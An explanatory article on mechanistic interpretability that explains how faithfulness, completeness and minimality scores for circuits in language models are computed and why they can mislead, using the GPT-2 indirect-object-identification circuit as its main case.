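# Measuring whether an internal component explains a model's behaviour: faithfulness scores and their failures

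## How researchers test whether a component explains a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Most of the work concerns language models, which take a piece of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Researchers typically identify a few parts of a model and describe what each does. For example, they might claim that some parts detect that one of two names has occurred twice, and that others copy the other name into the answer. Nobody can confirm such a claim by inspection, because even a small model consists of over a hundred million unlabelled numbers. Researchers instead test it by altering some of the values passing through the model while it runs and measuring how the output changes. They usually reduce the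 result to a single number, called a faithfulness score, and treat a high score as evidence for the explanation.

### From components to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the computation at the end of a sentence can depend on a name near its beginning. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each.

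Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these parts fit together. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. At the end, the stream is therefore a plain sum:

final vector = initial vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

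After a rescaling step, a last matrix converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Only the differences between logits affect the result, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20).

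Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed. But later contributions depend on earlier ones. A head in the ninth layer takes its input from a stream to which eight layers have already added, so removing an early head also changes what later heads compute. The measured effect of removing a head therefore combines its own contribution with these downstream changes.

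A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can change separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or the connection between two parts. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as the subgraph responsible for the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The second definition is easier to apply, but because a subgraph qualifies by scoring well, calling it a circuit leaves open whether the model actually uses it to produce the behaviour.

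### Removing and replacing activations

An activation is the output a component produces on a particular prompt. Researchers ablate a component by overwriting its activation with something that lacks the information it normally carries, then running the rest of the model. The crudest method, zero ablation, replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant. Mean ablation instead substitutes the average activation over a set of prompts, which removes only the information that varies across the set. For example, if the prompts share a sentence structure but contain different names, the mean still carries the information that a name belongs in a given position, but not which name.

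Resample ablation takes the replacement from one other prompt, so the experimenter needs two: a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study. For example, a competent model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt differs in the detail that decides the answer. In this example, it might have three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious next word.

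Ablation by resampling is one use of activation patching, a more general technique that inserts an activation recorded on one prompt into the model's run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with factual recall. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would instead locate components that respond to the language of the text. Neither pair would reveal components that behave identically on both prompts, however much the model depends on them.

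Patching can run in two directions. Ablating a component during a clean run tests necessity. If the right answer disappears, the model needed what that component carried. Inserting the component's clean activation into a corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the right answer comes back, that activation was enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that a component can pass one test and fail the other. In the first, component C gives the right output only when A and B both supply the right signal. Ablating either A or B breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but restoring just one of them in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back. In the second, C needs the signal from only one of the two. Restoring either is enough, and ablating either alone does no harm because the other still supplies the signal. A researcher who ablated A and B one at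 a time in this second circuit would conclude that neither mattered.

Real models contain such backups. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same split for a simplified model. Without further assumptions, the quantity that determines sufficiency under patching and the quantity that determines necessity under ablation do not constrain each other.

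A positive sufficiency result can also lead researchers to overlook other components that the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean activation recovers "Prize" because that activation already contains the result of everything upstream, but restoring the head alone does not. The head therefore appears to contribute nothing on this test, although the neuron needs its output in an ordinary run.

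### Scoring a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers commonly ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They most often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". This measure suits a network whose components add their outputs to the residual stream, because adding a fixed amount to the stream shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount.

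Take a made-up case. The full model gives the correct name a logit of 5.0 and the wrong name 2.0, a difference of 3.0. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the two logits are 3.0 and 0.4, a difference of 2.6. The logit difference recovered is the second difference as a percentage of the first:

(3.0 − 0.4) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 2.6 / 3.0 ≈ 87%

The correct name is about 20 times as likely as the wrong one in the full model and about 13 times as likely in the circuit. The score does not reflect the drop in both logits. A third word with a logit of 3.5 could now be the circuit's top prediction, and the score would still be 87%.

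The percentage also depends on which logit difference counts as 0%. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) subtract the logit difference that remains when every component is ablated. If that remainder were 0.6 in the example, the circuit would recover 2.0 out of 2.4, or 83%. They also point out that some researchers use the score to test whether a circuit performs the task well, while others use it to test whether the circuit matches the model, including any parts that push towards the wrong answer. A circuit that recovered 120% of the logit difference would be excellent at the task but a flawed match for the model.

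KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) serves the second purpose more directly. It compares the model's full distribution over next tokens, p, with the circuit's, q:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate in either direction. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the circuit assigns them 80% and 20%, the result is about 0.04 using natural logarithms.

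Loss, the quantity that training reduces, measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. When researchers replace part of a model with a substitute that is easier to understand, they often report how much of the loss it recovers. If removing a layer raises the loss from 3.0 to 5.0 and adding the substitute lowers it to 3.2, the substitute has recovered 1.8 of the 2.0 increase, or 90%.

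Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot establish whether a head's effect would stay the same if an earlier head changed. If patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5, that result alone doesn't justify reusing the figure when describing the rest of the circuit. Testing whether the effect stays the same requires changing both heads. When they did so for one pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Reusing the original figure would have made little difference for that pair, but they treat the result as exploratory, and it may not hold for other pairs.

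### Faithfulness and the score that stands in for it

The term "faithfulness" predates circuit research. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge has no reason to distrust it. They would also keep human opinion out of the measurement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They expect faithfulness to come in degrees, because any explanation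 simpler than the model must leave something out.

Ablation-based scores at least partly meet Jacovi and Goldberg's demand to leave human opinion out. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to using human-provided correct answers, since a model's mistakes need explaining too. This objection applies to a logit difference that takes the correct answer as its reference, but not to KL divergence. However, ablation-based scores measure the circuit's output, while faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns how that output is produced. Circuit researchers have tended to use "faithfulness" for both. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call a circuit faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce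 the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind tests that compare outputs, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. As stated, this is false, because a table of memorised sums and a procedure for carrying digits can agree on every sum in the table. A high score is still limited evidence for an account of the mechanism, since a badly wrong account will often fail to reproduce the behaviour. A low score is not decisive either. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which then compute under conditions they would not meet in an ordinary run.

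An imperfect proxy for faithfulness can be good enough as long as nobody optimises for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In the general form now known as Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its target once people or algorithms optimise the measure. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes several ways this can happen, and two of them apply readily to circuits. If the score is only loosely correlated with faithfulness, the highest-scoring of a thousand candidate circuits will probably owe part of its score to something else. A hard enough search may also reach circuits quite unlike those for which the correlation originally held.

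One way researchers can raise a faithfulness score is through their choice of experimental settings. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six decisions in an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate single connections or whole components. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six decisions the same way. A researcher who tries a few reasonable settings and reports the one that favours the circuit has optimised the score a little, even without intending to mislead.

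Algorithms that search through candidate circuits optimise the faithfulness score much more strongly than human analysts do. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents to search for circuits, warns that a circuit can reach high faithfulness and still be "an artefact of the reward". Its safeguards include checking whether the circuit contains the components that human analysts had already found, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails.

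Altering the model can also raise the score without changing the explanation, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) argues for an older family of explanation scores.

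## The GPT-2 circuit that recovered 87% of the logit difference

In 2022 Wang and colleagues tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small all the way from the input tokens to the answer. In the earlier example of this behaviour, John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to somebody, and the model had to supply Mary's name. The researchers called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but it failed the hardest test of one of the two further criteria they devised.

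### The task and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the subject of the main clause. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name, the name that wasn't repeated, a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

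Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out these steps. They worked backwards to find them, looking first for heads that directly changed the final logits, then for heads that changed what those heads attended to, and so on towards the input. They mainly used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the replacement activation reaches only a chosen destination while the other attention heads keep their original outputs. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads this way and sorted those 26 into seven classes.

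| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
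| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute to the answer mainly when the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support several of these roles. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the model's representation of a name through each head's weights and checked whether the name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, which gave false information about which name was repeated and where it had first occurred. The model then preferred the wrong name by a logit difference of 3.16. They checked the duplicate-token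 and induction heads less thoroughly because they lacked time.

"Interpretability in the Wild" scored the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. These sentences used the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Every ordinary sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, which the second step of the algorithm needs.

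They left the MLP layers intact throughout, so the score covers only the attention heads. The MLP layers also matter for the task. Ablating all of them except the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, which means the model now gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when only circuit C works normally, and let M be the full model. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the distance between the two:

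|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit therefore recovered 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%, under these particular ablation settings.

### A simpler circuit with a better score

For comparison, Wang and colleagues scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, only two of the four induction heads and only two of the three duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.1. Someone judging by faithfulness score alone would choose this circuit, since it is half the size of the original circuit and has less than a quarter of the error. Yet it leaves out ten heads that Wang and colleagues had found to affect the answer directly, either in the ordinary model or after they ablated the name movers.

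The negative heads explain much of this. They lower the logit of the correct name, so leaving them out of a circuit raises its logit difference. An appendix gives 4.07 for the 26-head circuit without its two negative heads, well above the full model's 3.56. (The same appendix implies 2.62 for the intact circuit, not 3.10, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the headline result, but the direction is clear.)

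Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with helpful heads worth 3 and no negative heads also totals 3, so it scores 100% even though it lacks two-fifths of the helpful contribution and all of the negative heads. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits. KL divergence helps somewhat, but it also responds to changes in the output that are unrelated to the task. Researchers still find circuits that outperform the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies Wang and colleagues' three criteria to a different behaviour, describes one with 189 heads.

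### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. Several heads that had contributed little before the ablation now supplied most of the answer. The negative heads also suppressed the correct name less, and one began to promote it.

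They labelled eight of the newly important heads "backup name movers" and describe the cut-off as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two each attend mainly to one occurrence of "John".

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it between whole attention layers of another language model during factual recall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it across model families and sizes when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was usually partial and varied widely between prompts. Some behaviours may lack a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the main circuit for animacy (roughly, whether a word refers to a living thing) from each of four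 models and searching again. The second search recovered almost nothing, although it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

Self-repair can make the most important components look the least important. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare it to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Removing only her throw would not change the outcome, because Billy's rock would then break the bottle. When they patched each group of heads in GPT-2 small by itself, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When they also held various later components at their ordinary values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

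In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-measured the takeover on their own prompts. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups do part of the repair.

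It is less clear what the backups do when nothing is missing. Wang and colleagues guessed that they resulted from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network and so rewards robustness. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose instead that the backups are always active. They changed the signal from two of the name movers in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have if the other name were correct, rather than deleting it. If a head became active only after a large disruption, its response should stay flat at first and then rise. Seven of the ten later heads they tested instead changed gradually, close to a straight line, and always in the direction opposite to the name movers. On this account, the later heads already counteract part of the name movers' signal in the ordinary model, and ablation only removes that opposition.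 The evidence comes from ten heads in one small model, and it supports a smooth response more strongly than a straight-line one. If this account is right, an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour should include the backups too.

### Completeness and minimality

Because the model performed almost as well without its name movers, Wang and colleagues concluded that faithfulness alone could not show that a circuit contained everything relevant. They illustrated this with a model in which two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, run in parallel and feed an OR operation, so either is enough to produce the right answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only C₁ omits half of the mechanism.

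Their completeness criterion exposes the omission by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model. Write C \ K for circuit C without the set of components K. Then:

incompleteness score = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

A complete circuit C has a small score for every subset K of C. C₁ is incomplete because its score is large when K is all of C₁. Removing K then leaves the circuit empty, while the model still has C₂. If a working path gives a logit difference of 3 and an empty circuit gives 0, the score is |0 − 3| = 3.

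Completeness alone would not stop a researcher from including the entire model, so the minimality criterion requires every component to earn its place. For each component v in C, there must be some set K of other components in C for which the following score is high:

minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

In the circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one essential part of C₁ has no effect because C₂ still works, so ablating parts one at a time would make that part look useless. But if K is C₂, the circuit without K depends entirely on C₁. Removing the part then lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, which gives it a score of 3.

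A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried removing ten random subsets and then each class of heads in turn. The incompleteness scores were small, which they took as a sign that the circuit was complete. A simpler circuit had a better faithfulness score but did badly on the same tests, because the removals hurt its performance far more than the full model's.

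Their last test was a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09. By coincidence, that is also 87% of the model's logit difference, but here it measures disagreement between circuit and model. One of the sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not say what such mixtures had in common. The simpler circuit did about as badly. Because the criterion covers every subset, one set with a score of 3.09 is enough to show that the 26-head circuit is incomplete. The random and class-wise tests still support the weaker conclusion that it is more complete than the simpler circuit.

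Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This threshold is low, especially since Wang and colleagues could choose a different set K of other heads to remove first for each head they tested. One backup head passed because removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 in a circuit already weakened by other removals. The score is also an absolute value, so a head can pass even if removing it improves the circuit. One name mover passed because removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The test shows that a head has some effect in some condition, but not that it does the job described.

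### Counterexamples to the criteria

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, written during a research training programme in winter 2023–24, Niels and Iván examined the three criteria. They built toy models in which the formulas give results that conflict with the ideas behind them.

In one of these models, component A performs the task perfectly on its own. Two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel when the model sums all the outputs. Niels and Iván use zero ablation, so removing one constant leaves the other uncancelled and performance drops to zero. Each constant therefore passes the minimality test. The circuit with all three components is faithful, complete and minimal, but so is A alone. The minimality test fails to rule out the constants because it removes components one at a time, and these two can be removed without harm only as a pair.

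In the same model, the circuit made up of A and +1 counts as incomplete, because it fails even when K is empty and the incompleteness score reduces to the faithfulness error. Removing +1 makes the circuit complete, although in ordinary usage removing part of something makes it less complete. Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants count as a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal.

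Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which would avoid the problem in this example because the average of a constant is the constant itself. It would not help with two components whose outputs vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel. The negative heads show that real models contain at least partial cancellation, so the objection matters somewhat in practice.

In another of their toy models, component B₁ does part of the task and suppresses a backup, B₂, which takes over if B₁ is removed. A circuit with B₁ but not B₂ is faithful and minimal but incomplete, so researchers must list every backup to meet the completeness criterion. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against this requirement. Nobody ablates a model in normal use, so a component that acts only after ablation seems not to belong in an account of normal behaviour. But researchers who test their accounts by ablation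 will encounter the backups even if they have not listed them.

### Finding AND and OR structure

Many later researchers have replaced the search over subsets with a single test. They ablate the circuit itself and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a formula of this kind, which in the notation above is:

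completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here F(∅) is the result with everything ablated, and a perfect circuit scores 0. In the OR example, C₁ alone scores 1, the worst result, because C₂ still produces the full behaviour. When K is the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues' criterion uses the same comparison as this formula.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) favour the single test because it is more stable. They ran one search algorithm with five random seeds and scored the resulting circuits both ways. The older score, computed from five sampled subsets, averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6, while the newer single-test score averaged 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.13. However, a single test cannot reveal the kind of failure that the greedy search found. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that removing a circuit may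 ruin performance on a task because the circuit contains general-purpose parts, so they subtract the damage that the same removal does to other tasks.

Neither score shows where the missing alternatives are. Chen and colleagues look for them by combining the two directions of patching. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's two imaginary circuits, ablating components in a clean run (noising) finds every input to an AND but tends to miss inputs to an OR. Restoring components in a corrupted run (denoising) does the reverse. Most circuit searches use only noising and favour small circuits. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one input from each OR, so searching for a small, faithful circuit encourages discarding the backups.

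Their method runs the search twice, once by noising and once by denoising. It labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In an ADDER, each input contributes its own amount. They checked these labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two inputs to the same component and measuring, in KL divergence, how much of that component's effect on the output remained.

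| Type | Both inputs kept | One input kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

This is the pattern we would expect if the labels are right. The inputs to an OR also came almost exclusively from heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, as expected if they are interchangeable, whereas an AND typically combined heads with different roles. Chen and colleagues then compared circuits with equal numbers of connections on three tasks. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and removing them reduced task performance more.

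The labels depend on the two searches being equally strict. If noising returns many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND. Chen and colleagues therefore make both searches return about the same number of connections. The scheme also has no label for other logical relations, such as XOR, where a component responds when exactly one of two inputs is active.

Researchers who already know the main heads can search for backups more directly. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, both before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In this ranking, a randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list placed above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

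Gong and colleagues then compared how removing the name movers affected a circuit without backups and the full model. The two effects differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit cut the gap to 0.24, lower than the 0.30 of Wang and colleagues' own circuit, although only four of the eight were on the published list of backups. A cruder ranking, which picked heads with large effects after the name movers were removed, cut the gap further, to 0.18. But ablating those heads matched ablating the known backups less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.46 against 0.17 for the main method. This narrower completeness score, too, was better for the set of heads that resembled the known mechanism less.

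## The same circuit measured in other ways

Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% under one set of experimental settings. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit under other reasonable settings and got results above 100% and below 0%. A negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one.

### Six choices in one experiment

The six choices that make up an ablation experiment appear below, with the settings behind the 87%.

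| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Divide the model into layers, heads and MLP layers, or neurons | Heads |
| Component type | Ablate nodes (whole components), edges (single connections) or branches (complete paths from input to output) | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or specify where each component counts | Specified positions |
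| Direction | Remove information from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set | Intervene on the circuit, or on everything outside it | Everything outside |

The last two choices combine into four tests, two of which researchers have used to measure faithfulness. One removes everything outside the circuit from a clean run, and the other restores the circuit in a corrupted run. Restoring is the less strict test because the clean activations it inserts can also affect the output through connections outside the circuit.

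Changing the component type produced the most awkward result for the published circuit. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection between two of the 26 heads intact, including connections that their description leaves out. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the connections outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. At the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median was well over 100%. This test best matches the circuit as described, so the 87% is actually the score of a somewhat larger circuit.

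The score also depended on the replacement value. Activations from single prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than averages over such prompts, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. A likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the circuit towards wrong answers. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used another set-up, with 50 prompts from one template and connections to the MLP layers included. The circuit's logit difference was 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11.

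The replacement value had its most dramatic effect on a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they inserted activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, and the circuit by itself also scored 0%. The inserted activations had not merely removed the answer but supplied a wrong one. (The researchers who proposed this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result does not refute them.)

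### Averaging over prompts

Even with all six choices settled, a researcher has to combine the results from many prompts into one percentage. Let m be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and c the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged each quantity first and then divided:

ratio of means = mean(c) / mean(m)

The alternative is to work out a percentage for each prompt and average those:

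mean of ratios = mean(c / m)

Suppose there are two prompts. On one, the model's logit difference is 5.0 and the circuit's is 4.0, or 80%. On the other, the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1.0, or 200%. Then:

ratio of means = (4.0 + 1.0) / (5.0 + 0.5) ≈ 91%

mean of ratios = (80% + 200%) / 2 = 140%

The mean of ratios was also substantially higher on the indirect-object prompts. Neither formula is clearly better. The ratio of means gives most weight to prompts on which the model strongly prefers one name. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, but it becomes unstable when the model is nearly undecided, because m is then close to zero. If m is 0.01 and c is 3, that prompt's score is 30,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* is one paper that still uses the ratio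 of means.

Both formulas also let opposite errors cancel. If the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 1 on one and 7 on the other, either formula gives 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The real circuit has a similar problem. Its scores on the middle half of the prompts alone spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a respectable average hid many poor matches. Some of the variation was systematic, with the circuit scoring higher when the repeated name came first (John, Mary, John) than when the correct name did (Mary, John, John). The three-step algorithm doesn't predict this difference, because it looks for a repeated name wherever it occurs.

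### A model with a known algorithm

Nobody knows the true circuit for the indirect-object task, so these disagreements might only mean that some settings are worse than others. Miller and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a model whose algorithm is known exactly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer without training. One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

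The model works in two steps:

1. An MLP layer marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0.
2. An attention head averages these marks over the tokens up to the current position.

The head needs the marks from the MLP layer to do the second step. It also has a direct connection to the input, from which it uses only the position of each token. Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt preserves the position information, because the third token is third in every prompt. This ablation therefore changes nothing, and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit must include the connection.

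Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the circuit, which is correct under zero ablation. They then used this circuit to grade three search algorithms that relied on activations from other prompts, and none recovered it fully. Their own algorithm did recover it perfectly with zero ablation. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference circuit, adapted two of the algorithms to ablate connections instead of whole components, and graded all three again. This time, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had noticed part of the problem, since they scrambled the position information in their corrupted prompts so that the search could find components that depend only on position.

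This also happens in trained models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task about program code in which both prompts of a pair contain the same variable name. Patching between the two prompts cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies this name to the final token. Mean ablation over many prompts can reveal it, because the name varies from pair to pair.

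Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. The score is still not arbitrary, because each ablation in X-Proportion corresponds to a clear question with one right answer. Zero ablation identifies the connections the model needs for the whole computation, while resample ablation identifies those that carry what differs between prompts. Researchers face the same choice in the indirect-object task. They should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, and averages over similar sentences if they take that tendency as given. Averages over unrelated text would also remove the tendency, so researchers who report using "mean ablation" need to specify which prompts they averaged over.

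Stating the question also settles some of the other choices. If a circuit is described as connections, the test should ablate connections, and if it is described at particular token positions, the test should be done at those positions. Stating the question doesn't settle choices that have no theoretical interest but still change the score, such as whether the average comes from seven prompts or a hundred. Miller and colleagues accept that often no method is clearly correct. In those cases, the best available check is whether a finding holds under several reasonable settings.

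Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking of backup heads with four replacement rules, and under each rule a backup ranked above another head between 94% and 97% of the time. Other findings depend on the method. Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they came from when the ablation used activations from other prompts. This advantage was not statistically significant in any model under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it disappeared and even reversed in two models. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a search that used corrupted prompts throughout found circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. Under mean ablation, these circuits scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third. Such checks are becoming more common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main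 experiments under a second ablation method, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests how much its results depend on the replacement instead of assuming that one circuit is correct for every replacement.

### Optimal ablation

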